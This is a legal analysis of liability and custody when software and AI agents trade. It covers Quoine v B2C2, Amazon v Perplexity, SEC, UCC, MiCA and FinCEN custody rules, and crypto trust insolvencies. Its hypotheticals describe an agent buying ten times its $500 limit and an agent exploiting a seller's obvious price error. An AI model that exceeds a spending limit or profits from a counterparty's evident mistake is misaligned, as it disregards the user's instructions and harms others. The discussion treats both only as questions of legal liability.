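The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the main authority on mistakes in contracts between programs. The judges knew of no earlier case about this kind of mistake in algorithmic trading.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98% of its market-making trades, keeping offers to buy and sell open so that others could always trade. Its market-making program set prices from those on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program to match, so the program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. No warning appeared because the alert for such failures was off.

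Over the next six days, other customers used up most of the existing offers. Two customers, the firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, were trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. The exchange's software monitored such loans by estimating the cost of buying the ether back at the prices then on offer. On the night of 19 April, so few offers remained that the software flagged both customers as possibly unable to repay. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

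That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The program's designer, Maxime Boonen, had realised there might sometimes be too few orders to calculate from, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether to keep it running. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2's program offered ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin, and the exchange's software accepted.

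The majority counted 13 trades, while the dissenting judge referred to seven matched orders. In total, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin, or around 250 times that rate. The exchange had sold some 3,000 bitcoin on Pulsar's behalf, though Pulsar owned about 13.5.

At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued, relying on the exchange's terms, which made filled orders irreversible. The trial judge ruled for B2C2 on this point, and the appeal court agreed by four to one, although it rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust.

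### What the programmer knew, or what a trader would have seen

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, meaning that only one party to the contract was mistaken. In Singapore, such a contract is void if the mistake concerns a fundamental term and the other party actually knew about it. If the other party did not know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

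No human at either firm knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority asked what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They considered whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he set it to exploit such a mistake. They looked at his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the programs made the contract. If only his knowledge when writing the code counted, a trader could later discover a fault on the other side, leave the program running to profit from it, and claim ignorance.

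Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price, and he learned of Quoine's fault only afterwards. The majority also held that no one was mistaken about a term of the contract. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but the prices were what both programs' code produced.

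Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He agreed that the mistake did not concern a contract term, but he would have set the trades aside under the court's more flexible equitable powers. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades were anything but the result of a gross error. Boonen's own email suggested that none could. In Lord Mance's view, computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and traders who use them do not agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction. He thought the majority's test required either foresight of this particular breakdown or proof that every possible trade at the fallback price would be a mistake.

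The majority considered it "wholly artificial" to ask what the traders would have agreed in person, since they had chosen to trade in a way where nobody reviews a deal first. They could have bargained for a right to review or cancel trades but did not. Certainty also matters because others may quickly rely on a trade. Before Quoine reversed the payments, B2C2's program had sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Lord Mance accepted that a court could refuse to undo a trade if undoing it would harm an innocent buyer, but nobody had argued that it would here.

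The dissent is more persuasive on these facts, because B2C2 recognised the error immediately and nobody suggested that returning the bitcoin would harm it. The price was 250 times the market rate. The majority's concern about certainty would be stronger if the price had been 30% above the market rate, because traders could reasonably disagree about whether that was an error.

Lord Mance also doubted that Quoine had even apparent authority to sell bitcoin that Pulsar did not own, a point neither side had argued. Without that authority, the trades might not have bound Pulsar, and the court would not have needed to consider mistake.

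### If a language model sets the price

Boonen chose the number 10, and the court could ask him why. When a language model generates a price, often nobody has chosen the price or the rule that produced it. The developer trained the model on large amounts of text, the provider wrote general instructions, and the user gave it a goal. The same request may produce a different price the next day. The majority reasoned about deterministic programs, and the trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

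Suppose a court applied the majority's test anyway. A fault causes a seller's system to list a token at a hundredth of its value, and a user's software agent buys 500 dollars' worth overnight. The developer has never heard of the token, the provider only told the model to look for good prices, and the user doesn't learn of the purchase until morning. None of them knew about the seller's mistake, so the user would probably keep the profit.

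This would be so even if the model's written reasoning identified the price as an obvious error. Courts normally attribute a human agent's knowledge to the principal, but that rule applies only to legal agents, and the program is not one. The result is harder to defend than the one in *Quoine*, where B2C2's program could not have detected the error. A court might avoid it by extending the attribution rule to software, or by holding that the user should have known that the program might exploit such errors.

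Lord Mance's test needs less adjustment because it does not depend on why anyone wrote the program. A court can apply it whether the price came from a fixed rule or a language model. The seller in this example would probably recover the tokens, because any reasonable trader would recognise the price as an error. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law is closer to his approach than to the majority's, since it depends on what the other party knew or should have known about the unexpected action. But if that party also used a program and no person was watching, a court would still have to decide whose knowledge counts.

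### An order for ten times too much

Suppose a user tells a software agent to "buy up to 500 dollars of X", and it buys 5,000 dollars' worth at the market price.

If a human agent had done this, the result would depend on apparent authority, because the agent had no actual authority to spend more than 500 dollars. If the user had given the agent full access to the account and told the seller nothing about a limit, the seller could reasonably believe that the order was authorised. The purchase would then bind the user, who could claim the loss from the agent. If the seller knew about the limit, the purchase would not bind the user unless the user ratified it. A user who finds the mistake and waits to see whether X goes up risks ratifying the purchase.

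The same reasoning applies to software if a court treats the provider as the legal agent. If it instead treats the program as a tool, the user in effect placed an order for $5,000.

Under the US statutes, the contract very likely binds the user. Section 14 makes it irrelevant that nobody reviewed the order, and section 9 attributes the order to the user. Section 10's protection for human errors does not apply, because the user asked for the right amount and their own program made the mistake. The user could undo the purchase if the seller had agreed to obtain a confirmation code for orders over $1,000 and failed to ask for one. E-SIGN would not help the user, since it only prevents a court from rejecting the contract on the ground that a program made it.

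The UNCITRAL model law would also attribute the order to the user. Article 8 would help the user only if the seller had reason to know that the user did not expect the order. The seller normally would have no reason to know this, because an order for 5,000 dollars at the market price looks like any other. That could change if the order came with a payment token that stated a limit of 500 dollars.

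The user would also lose under the majority's approach in *Quoine*. The contract was for 5,000 dollars, and the user mistakenly assumed that the software would follow instructions, much as Pulsar assumed that the exchange would work. Lord Mance's test probably leads to the same result, because nothing about the trade would look wrong to a reasonable trader who knew the market. The test would favour the user only if that trader also knew the user's private instruction. But then almost any departure from an instruction would look like an error, and sellers could rely on very few automated orders.

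US law accepts a somewhat wider range of mistakes. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a mistake about a basic assumption behind the contract can count even if it isn't about one of the terms. The mistake must also materially affect the exchange to the mistaken party's disadvantage, and that party must not bear the risk of it. Finally, either the other party must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. Pulsar would have had a better case under this rule than it had in Singapore. The user who bought too much of X would probably still lose, because the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake and a court could easily decide that people who delegate purchases to software accept the risk of such errors.

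Whether the seller knows about the limit therefore matters more than how clearly the user expressed it to the program. It is better still for the bank or exchange to enforce the limit, because an order that exceeds it then fails and there is no contract to dispute. The user's loss also depends on what the program bought. The user can sell 4,500 dollars of a widely traded share and lose only fees and any fall in the price, but may recover nothing from 4,500 dollars of non-refundable tickets.

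### The user's permission and the platform's consent

A user can let a software agent into an online account, but the company that runs the website may want to keep it out. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been litigating over this since November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's launch that Perplexity's software was not welcome. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if Comet had identified it as an AI agent, but Comet did not.

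Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the trial judge ordered the company to stop, finding that it probably accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the user's consent made no difference to that ruling.

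In August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The judges described the assistant as a tool and held that, on the evidence so far, the user accesses Amazon's computers with its help. Perplexity's servers exchanged information with the user's browser but did not enter Amazon's systems, so Perplexity probably did not "access" them under the statute. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. But the judges in that case had assumed, without discussion, that the company accessed Facebook's computers. The statute is also mainly criminal, and the Ninth Circuit worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users liable for helping Perplexity break it.

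The court's conclusion that the user is the one who acts fits DeMott's view of programs as tools, but the decision is narrow. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort, or whether a provider that exercised more control over its software might itself be accessing the website.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that Perplexity's tool was "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then continued in the trial court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon, in its amended complaint, alleges that Perplexity told the appeal court something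 inconsistent with what its own servers do. If Amazon can prove that the servers do more than the judges believed, the trial court may have to decide the question about control.

The ruling could put users at risk of losing their accounts, because Amazon can still restrict access through its terms of service, as the judges noted. If the user is the one accessing the website, the user is also the one who breaks a term that forbids software agents. A purchase the assistant had already made would probably still be a binding contract, because the anti-hacking statutes govern access to computer systems, and contract law determines whether the user has to pay.

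## Who has custody: holding the key, holding the asset and having power to trade

A provider whose software agent can bind a user to a trade does not necessarily have custody of the user's money. In the US, a registered investment adviser has custody if it can withdraw a client's money, even a small amount, but not merely because it can trade for the client. Other laws define custody or control differently because they have other purposes, so a company can be a custodian under one law and not under another.

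### The legal definitions

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, wrote **rule 206(4)-2**, known as the custody rule, to keep investment advisers from stealing or losing their clients' assets. An adviser has custody if it holds client funds or securities, directly or indirectly, or has any authority to obtain possession of them. An adviser that can withdraw a client's money by instructing the client's bank therefore has custody, and so does one that serves as trustee of a client's trust. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *SEC Staff Provides Important Custody-Related Regulatory Relief*, such an adviser must keep the assets with a "qualified custodian". Banks, broker-dealers and some similar institutions qualify. In most cases an independent accountant must make a surprise visit each year to verify the assets.

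The SEC has enforced this rule for digital assets. *SEC Custody Rule Creates Crypto Compliance Conundrum* (Browder, Littman and Passalacqua, 2024) discusses the SEC's charges against Galois Capital, a formerly registered adviser. Galois had kept a fund's tokens on exchanges that were not qualified custodians, including FTX, and the fund lost about half of its assets when FTX collapsed.

**Section 12-105 of the Uniform Commercial Code**, a model law on commercial transactions that most states have adopted in some form, defines "control" of a digital asset. Its purpose is to help decide who wins when two people claim the same asset. For example, someone who pays for a stolen token in good faith, without notice of the theft, can keep it if they have control. A person has control if the asset's record, or the system that records it, gives them:

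- the power to enjoy substantially all of the asset's benefit,
- the exclusive power to prevent others from doing so, and
- the exclusive power to transfer control to someone else.

The person must also be able to identify themselves as having these powers, and a private key is enough to do this. "Exclusive" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary English. Two people can share a power and each still have it exclusively, unless one can use it only with the other's cooperation while the other can act alone. A person can also have control through someone else who acknowledges holding the asset for them.

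The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) determines which companies need a licence to look after other people's tokens. It defines custody as safekeeping or controlling clients' crypto-assets, or "the means of access" to them, such as private keys, on the clients' behalf. A licensed custodian must record each client's holdings, keep them separate from its own, and compensate clients for losses attributable to it, up to the market value of what they lost. The regulation's preamble excludes suppliers of hardware or software for non-custodial wallets. Tokenised shares and other financial instruments come under separate EU rules.

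FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau for combating money laundering, issued guidance in 2019 on which wallet companies are money transmitters. Money transmitters must register, check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. The guidance has four criteria: who owns the value, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment network, and whether the intermediary has "total independent control" over the value. A company that runs a hosted wallet is a money transmitter, but someone who uses their own wallet to buy things for themselves is not.

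In 2020, FinCEN proposed requiring banks and money transmitters to report transactions above 10,000 dollars with self-held wallets and verify identities. It withdrew the proposal in October 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026).

### Applying the definitions to the 10,000 dollars

The table shows who has custody, control or the duties of a money transmitter in each arrangement. The SEC column applies to providers that are registered investment advisers, which many providers of software agents are not.

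| Arrangement | SEC custody rule | Control under section 12-105 | Custody under MiCA | Money transmitter under FinCEN's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked account | The provider if it can withdraw, but not if it can only trade | For tokens, the exchange; bank money and ordinary shares fall outside the section | For tokens, the exchange | For tokens, the exchange; banks and brokers have their own money-laundering rules |
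| Hosted wallet | The provider, if it holds the key or can order payments | The company with the key, and the user if that company acknowledges holding for the user | The company with the key | The company with the key |
| Capped permission | Probably the provider, if it runs the software agent's key | The user | Unclear, possibly the provider | Probably nobody |
| Sealed key or unattended contract | Probably nobody | Nobody, unless the user can withdraw at will | Nobody, if there is no intermediary | Possibly whoever operates the program |

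When a user links an account, whether the provider has custody under the SEC rule depends on how the user made the link. In a 2013 alert, SEC examiners counted advisers as having custody when they had unrestricted access through clients' own usernames and passwords, because they could withdraw the money. A connection that accepts only buy and sell orders does not give the provider that power. On a literal reading, even the power to make the small payments to data sellers that Coinbase permits could count as custody, because the rule has no minimum amount.

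A provider cannot avoid custody just by promising the user not to withdraw. SEC staff said in 2017 that an adviser may have custody if the client's agreement with the bank or broker lets the adviser withdraw money, even if the adviser's contract with the client forbids it. The bank is not a party to that contract and would carry out an instruction to withdraw anyway. A limit that the bank or exchange enforces is therefore more useful to both the provider and the user than one in the provider's terms.

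The hosted wallet is the easiest case, because a company that keeps the key and signs with it meets every definition of custody, whatever it calls the product. But the SEC rule covers only "funds or securities", and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said that most crypto tokens are not securities. A dollar stablecoin might count as funds, but a wallet of other tokens could fall outside the rule even though the provider can move them all.

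A permission capped at 200 dollars a day still lets the provider withdraw money, so a registered adviser that controls the software agent's key probably has custody. A 2017 staff letter supports this view. In it, the staff treated an adviser as having custody if a client let it send money to a named third party at times and in amounts the adviser chose. But the staff waived the surprise visit on several conditions, including that the adviser could not change the recipient. A wallet with a fixed list of payees is similar. If the software agent runs on the user's own computer and the provider has no access to its key, the provider probably does not have custody.

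The user in that arrangement still has control under the Uniform Commercial Code because they keep the main key and can act without the software agent. FinCEN's criteria also favour the provider, since it lacks total independent control. MiCA is harder to apply. The software agent's key is a means of access, and MiCA's definition of custody has no exception for small amounts, but the provider could argue that it only supplies software for the user's own wallet.

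When a chip or an unattended contract holds the money, the program cannot be the custodian because it is not a legal person. A user who can withdraw at any time probably has control. If no user can, it is possible that nobody has control. MiCA's preamble excludes fully decentralised services that have no intermediary. FinCEN took a broader position in 2019, writing that when a decentralised application transmits money, the definition of a money transmitter can apply to the application, its owners or operators, or both. In practice, a regulator would have to pursue the owners or operators.

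### When the user and the provider share a key

Suppose the user and the provider each hold one share of the key that controls the user's 10,000 dollars, and a transfer requires both shares. Neither can steal the money alone, and a software agent that goes wrong on the provider's servers cannot spend any of it without the user's approval.

Under FinCEN's guidance, a company that only adds a second signature to the owner's own is not a money transmitter. It becomes one if it records the value in its own accounts, if the owner can reach the payment network only through it, or if it has total independent control. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, both the user and the provider can have control, because neither can act without the other. An odd exception applies when the provider sold the user the tokens and keeps a key share that the user needs. The user's power is then not exclusive, so the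 user lacks control.

Many wallets instead have three shares, any two of which can sign, so that losing one share does not mean losing the money. If the user, the provider and an independent backup company hold one each, the provider cannot move the money alone. If the provider holds two, it can move everything alone, and the user needs its cooperation to move anything. The user then lacks control in their own right, and the provider very probably also has custody under the other definitions. In either case, a wallet company can truthfully advertise that the user holds a share of the key, so users need to know how many shares it takes to sign and who holds the others.

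The existing SEC rule does not mention key shares. A provider with one of two necessary shares could argue that it has no authority to obtain possession, because it cannot move the tokens without the client. That argument would fail under the SEC's October 2026 proposal, which treats an adviser that holds only a portion of the keys as holding them. This is stricter than FinCEN's approach, but the SEC is concerned with loss as well as theft, and a provider that loses a necessary share can make the tokens inaccessible.

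### When the provider can change the software

In another design, the user's key never leaves the user's phone, but the provider can update the app that uses it. An update could make the app sign a transfer of the entire 10,000 dollars without asking the user. The money is therefore safe only if the provider is honest and nobody breaks into its systems, even though the provider does not hold the key.

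None of these laws explicitly deals with this situation. The SEC rule depends on "authority", and a user who accepts automatic updates has not authorised the provider to take money. If the ability to change software were enough, the maker of the phone's operating system might have custody too. The case for custody is stronger if the signing program runs on the provider's servers and the provider can rewrite the program's rules at any time. Such a provider controls access in practice, even if its employees cannot read the key. MiCA's phrase "controlling [...] the means of access" fits that provider well, and FinCEN could reasonably find that it has total independent control.

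Under section 12-105, by contrast, a user who can also sign with another app probably keeps control, because the user does not need the provider's cooperation. The section concerns powers that come from the asset's record or the system that records it, and a wallet app is neither.

Providers can avoid the problem by delaying each wallet update for a week, so that the user has time to move the money, or by using a chip that releases the key only to a version of the code that the user has approved. A provider that does neither has a weak claim to be non-custodial, even if no regulator has yet challenged it.

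### Whether power to trade is custody

When the SEC revised the custody rule in 2003, it explained that authority to place trades is not custody. Custodians generally release a client's cash only when the securities arrive, and securities only when the cash arrives. This practice, called delivery versus payment, lets an adviser exchange one asset for another but not take either, so an adviser can have complete discretion over what to buy without having custody.

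Letting a software agent trade but not withdraw works well for widely traded shares but less well for obscure tokens. A thief who controls the agent could list a nearly worthless token for 10,000 dollars and have the agent buy it. The exchange would deliver what the agent ordered, and the thief would have the money without a withdrawal. In October 2022, thieves did something similar at FTX, trading a little-known token from customers' accounts with access keys the customers had created for 3Commas, a company that runs trading bots. Permission to trade but not withdraw is safest when the exchange also restricts which assets the agent can buy.

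In February 2023 the SEC proposed a safeguarding rule that would have redefined custody to include discretionary authority over client assets, including the power to trade them, as Carlton Fields' *SEC Proposes to Remake Advisers Act Custody Rule for a Modern World* explains. It would also have extended the custody rule from funds and securities to all client assets, including every kind of crypto, artwork and real estate. A robo-adviser that chose trades without asking the client would have had custody even if it never held the assets. Katten's *SEC proposes amendments to the custody rule* describes an exception from the surprise examination for advisers that could only order delivery-versus-payment trades through a qualified custodian.

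The proposal would also have required the custodian to have "possession or control", meaning roughly that no one could transfer the asset without the custodian taking part. DWT's *Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets* (2023) doubted that custodians could meet this requirement for crypto, because the SEC itself acknowledged that exclusive control of a crypto asset could be harder to prove. A custodian that has the key cannot easily show that nobody else has a copy.

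Bank associations, including the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, opposed the 2023 proposal. One of their main objections was that banks would have had to hold client assets, including cash, in accounts protected from the bank's creditors, whereas a bank normally treats a deposit as its own money and lends it out. They also objected to the written assurances that custodians would have had to give advisers, including a promise to compensate clients for losses caused by the custodian's negligence. They argued that these terms would make custody more expensive and lead some banks to stop offering it.

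The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The concern behind it was valid, because someone who can trade freely can do great damage, but the remedy was poorly suited to the problem. A qualified custodian would have carried out the order to buy the worthless token like any other, and an accountant would have discovered the purchase months later at the earliest.

In a September 2025 letter, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement against advisers that treated certain state-chartered trust companies as banks for holding clients' crypto and the cash clients reasonably need for crypto transactions. The letter did not change the status of trading authority. One condition, according to Dechert (2025), is that the adviser must check, before hiring the trust company and every year afterwards, that the state has authorised it to provide this service. Morgan Lewis' *Crypto custody breakthrough*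 (2025) reports that Commissioner Hester Peirce welcomed the clarity in a "regulatory gray zone", while Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw sharply criticised the letter. A staff letter does not bind the courts, and later staff can withdraw it.

The SEC took up both issues in a proposal of 1 October 2026, Release IA-7023. The proposal would write the position on state trust companies into the rules. It is also meant to let advisers trade at their discretion without triggering custody requirements, according to *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* (Shaw, 2026). That is the opposite of the 2023 approach. A provider whose software agent can only place orders in a linked account would remain outside the custody rule.

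### The 2026 proposal for advisers that hold keys

The proposal would also let advisers hold clients' crypto themselves in limited circumstances. The SEC calls this "self-custody", a term that most crypto users apply to people who hold their own keys. *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) reports Peirce's clarification that here it means the adviser acting as custodian. The SEC justifies the provision on the grounds that custodians may take many months to support a new token. CryptoDesk's *The SEC Just Proposed a New Crypto Custody Rule* (2026) notes that for advisers' clients the new provisions would apply only to crypto assets that are funds or securities, so the gap in the existing rule would remain.

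The most detailed account of the conditions is Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026), an opinion piece by a self-declared bitcoin holder that cites the release closely. An adviser that holds keys would have to:

- find in writing, at the start and again every quarter, that no permitted custodian is available for the asset,
- document that it has the necessary expertise,
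- have two people authorise every transaction,
- keep each client's assets at addresses it uses for no one else,
- obtain a report on its internal controls from an outside accountant, within six months and then every year, and
- keep the key material inside the firm, which rules out giving the client a share.

Clients would receive quarterly statements listing their blockchain addresses, so they could check the balances themselves. They would also have to agree in writing to treat the crypto as a financial asset that the adviser holds for them as an intermediary. This agreement would matter mostly if the adviser became insolvent.

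The two-person condition would prevent a software agent from signing alone. A program is not a person, so a second program that checks the first would not satisfy the condition, and neither would one employee who approves whatever the program suggests. The agent could still choose the trades and prepare the transfers, but two people would have to authorise each transfer. At 200 transfers a day, the firm would need 400 approvals, and people working at that rate are unlikely to examine each transfer carefully. The firm could ask the SEC to accept advance approval of a whole class of transfers, such as all those below 200 dollars to listed addresses, but that would weaken a safeguard meant to stop any single person or compromised system from moving a client's assets.

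The written finding would also slow the software down, because it could not buy a new token and keep it in the adviser's wallet until the adviser had established that no custodian supports that token. These conditions favour leaving the assets with a custodian and giving the software permission only to trade. That seems sensible for users, since the custodian can then enforce limits that the software cannot change.

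The ban on sharing keys with clients is harder to defend. The SEC considered letting the client hold a key share required for every transfer, and acknowledged that this would reduce the risk of unauthorised transfers by the adviser. It objected that clients might store their shares carelessly or lose them, and the assets with them. It also worried that frequent traders would miss opportunities while waiting for clients. Bureaucracy Times argues that this last objection protects the adviser's strategy rather than the client's coins. That is a little unfair, because a missed trade can cost the client money too. But a backup share held by an independent company would largely solve the problem of lost shares, and the proposal would not let clients accept slower trading in return for a veto.

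Another weakness is that the adviser itself decides whether a suitable custodian exists. An adviser that wants to hold the keys has a reason to conclude that none exists, although it would have to defend that finding to SEC examiners.

The SEC estimates that the proposal would cost about $4.06 billion over ten years, in present value at a 3% discount rate, or $3.45 billion at 7%. It could quantify only about $1.5 million and $1.3 million of benefits, respectively. These figures do not show whether the proposal is worthwhile, because the SEC could not quantify what it considers the main benefit, investors' access to crypto through advisers and funds. Holding keys is the largest cost, at about $434,000 per adviser per year. For a provider with 4,340 users who each have $10,000, that equals 1% of each user's money every year. Using a custodian, where one exists, would probably be cheaper for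 small providers.

The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 6 October 2026. The SEC is taking comments until 7 December and could still revise or abandon any part of the proposal. Until the SEC adopts a final rule, a registered adviser with custody of a client's funds or securities must generally keep them with a qualified custodian, even if no such custodian supports the token its software would otherwise buy.

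## Whose property it is if the provider fails

When a company that holds users' money becomes insolvent, a court may have to decide whether the money belongs to the users or to the company. If the company held it on trust, the liquidator has to return it to the users. If the company merely owed them money, they are unsecured creditors, who share what is left with everyone else the company owes. Custody does not settle who owns the assets, because a company can hold the only key to its users' tokens or to its own.

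The question matters most for hosted wallets. With a linked account, a user whose provider fails loses the service but keeps the 10,000 dollars. If the bank or broker that holds the account fails, deposit insurance or special rules for brokers' customers usually protect the user up to a limit.

### What each user would get back

Suppose 100 users each have 10,000 dollars in tokens with a provider. The provider fails with 600,000 dollars' worth of tokens left, and it owes another 400,000 dollars to landlords, suppliers and lenders.

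If the provider held the tokens on trust, the users share all 600,000 dollars and get 6,000 dollars each, while the other creditors get nothing. If the users are unsecured creditors, they share the same 600,000 dollars with the other creditors, and the claims total 1.4 million dollars. Everyone gets about 43 cents on the dollar, or 4,286 dollars for each user.

The difference is smaller if some of the remaining assets always belonged to the company. If the provider has 450,000 dollars in users' tokens and 150,000 in its own cash, each user under a trust gets 4,500 dollars from the tokens and can claim the missing 5,500 from the cash, alongside the other creditors.

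| What the provider has left | Each user's recovery under a trust | Each user's recovery as an unsecured creditor |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 dollars in users' tokens | 6,000 dollars | 4,286 dollars |
| 450,000 dollars in users' tokens and 150,000 in its own cash | 5,368 dollars | 4,286 dollars |

These figures exclude the cost of the insolvency, which can be large, and changes in token prices. Suppose the tokens in the first row triple in value during the case. Under a trust, the users own them and would get $18,000 each. A US bankruptcy court normally values an unsecured claim in dollars on the date of the filing, so unsecured users would get $10,000 each, and up to $400,000 would be left for interest and the company's shareholders.

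### What a trust requires

An express trust is one that somebody meant to create, as opposed to one that a court imposes as a remedy. It requires three certainties:

- **Intention:** the company's words or conduct must show that it meant to hold the assets for someone else. It does not have to use the word "trust".
- **Subject matter:** it must be clear which assets the trust covers.
- **Objects:** it must be clear who the beneficiaries are.

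Goldcorp, a New Zealand gold dealer, sold customers gold that it promised to store for them in bulk. After it failed, the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, ruled in 1994 that Goldcorp held no gold in trust for buyers of this "non-allocated" gold. They had certificates, but nobody could identify any particular gold as theirs.

The subject matter must also be property, and for years it was unclear whether digital tokens qualified. English law traditionally divided personal property into things a person can physically possess, such as a car, and rights a person can enforce by suing someone, such as a debt. A bitcoin fits neither category, because it has no physical form and nobody owes its holder anything.

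In *Ruscoe v Cryptopia Ltd (in Liquidation)* (2020), the High Court of New Zealand held that crypto coins are property. Justice Gendall applied a test from a 1965 English case, under which property must be definable, identifiable by third parties, capable of passing to them, and reasonably permanent. He thought it would be ironic if a simple debt were property but a coin, which has more of the features of property, were not. He also rejected the argument that a coin is only information, since people can copy information endlessly but can spend a coin only once. A Hong Kong judge adopted his reasoning in 2023 after considering case law from seven jurisdictions, which are listed in the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Commercial Law Review* (2023).

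Under the UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, a thing can be the object of property rights even if it fits neither traditional category of personal property. The Act took effect in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 2 December 2025. It closely follows recommendations by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. Judges must still work out which digital things qualify. The Act also has no rule about who owns a token that a company holds for a customer, so a token can be property and still belong to the company.

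### Four disputes over customers' tokens

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the dispute over mispriced ether, B2C2 also claimed that the exchange had held its bitcoin on trust and had breached that trust by reversing the trades. The trial judge agreed because Quoine held customers' assets separately from its own trading assets. The Singapore Court of Appeal reversed this part of his decision because it found no intention to create a trust. It held that segregation is necessary for a trust but not sufficient, since a company can put money in a separate account for its own reasons.

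The court also doubted that Quoine had segregated anything. Quoine's chief technical officer testified that the coins in the wallet did not have to match customers' balances, and that Quoine would buy more if it was short. The judges compared this to a bank deposit, where the balance is a record of what the bank owes. Quoine's risk statement also warned customers that it could not return their assets if it went bankrupt, which is hard to reconcile with a trust. But Quoine was solvent, so B2C2 could still enforce its contract, and losing on this point did it little harm.

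Cryptopia was a New Zealand exchange that went into liquidation in May 2019, four months after hackers stole about 30 million New Zealand dollars of its cryptocurrency. Its account holders had competing claims with its creditors and shareholders over the roughly 170 million dollars of cryptocurrency it still held. There were 960,143 account holders with positive balances, though some 104,000 of them were thought to have accounts worth nothing, and an estimated 37 creditors and 90 shareholders. Justice Gendall found that Cryptopia had held the coins on trust for the account holders, with a separate trust for each type of coin.

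Cryptopia kept all the private keys and pooled users' coins, along with some of its own. When two users traded, only its internal database changed. The creditors argued that this resembled Quoine, but the judge relied on several differences. Cryptopia did not trade with customers' coins, and its accounts did not list those coins as company assets. Quoine had been the main market maker on its own platform and had lent cryptocurrency without making sure its wallets could cover the loans.

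Cryptopia's terms did not mention a trust until August 2018, but Justice Gendall held that the trusts had existed from the time the company first held each coin for its users. The two courts do disagree about segregation. Some of Cryptopia's own coins were in the same pools as its users' coins, and Justice Gendall dealt with this by treating the company as one more beneficiary. That seems the better approach, since a pool with accurate records can be divided just as easily when the company owns a known share of it.

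Account holders won the ownership dispute but did not get their money quickly. In June 2026, the liquidators' firm, Grant Thornton (2026), was still seeking the directions needed to determine account holders' final entitlements, including whether Cryptopia should receive a distribution for its own share.

Gatecoin, a Hong Kong exchange, also failed in 2019. Its liquidators secured more than 50 cryptocurrencies worth over 140 million Hong Kong dollars, according to Taylor Wessing (2023). Clifford Chance, which acted for the liquidators, describes the three sets of terms Gatecoin had used in *Check before you click* (2023). The first, from January 2015, did not specify how Gatecoin held customers' assets. The second, from November 2016, expressly created a trust. The third, from March 2018, removed the trust language and disclaimed any fiduciary obligation.

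The court held that the third set of terms created no trust, and Gatecoin's conduct supported that conclusion. Latham & Watkins' *Hong Kong Court Confirms the Proprietary Nature of Cryptocurrencies* (2023) reports that Gatecoin used customers' assets for its own trading, did not have to keep an equivalent amount, and listed them on its balance sheet as its own. The court did find a trust under the first two sets, even though Gatecoin mixed deposits in 18 "Mother" wallets, according to Reed Smith. For the first set, the court inferred the intention to create a trust partly from an instruction to the person updating the terms that Gatecoin "holds the property on behalf of the client".

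Almost everyone was bound by the third set, which applied to anyone "visiting, accessing or using" the platform. Customers who had joined under a trust lost it by logging in after March 2018, so only those who never returned could still claim as beneficiaries. The liquidators doubted that a change of terms was enough to end an existing trust, particularly as there was no evidence that Gatecoin had told customers about the change. Their doubt seems justified. A trustee who wants beneficiaries to give up their property should normally have to explain what they are giving up, and a customer checking a balance has not meaningfully agreed to that.

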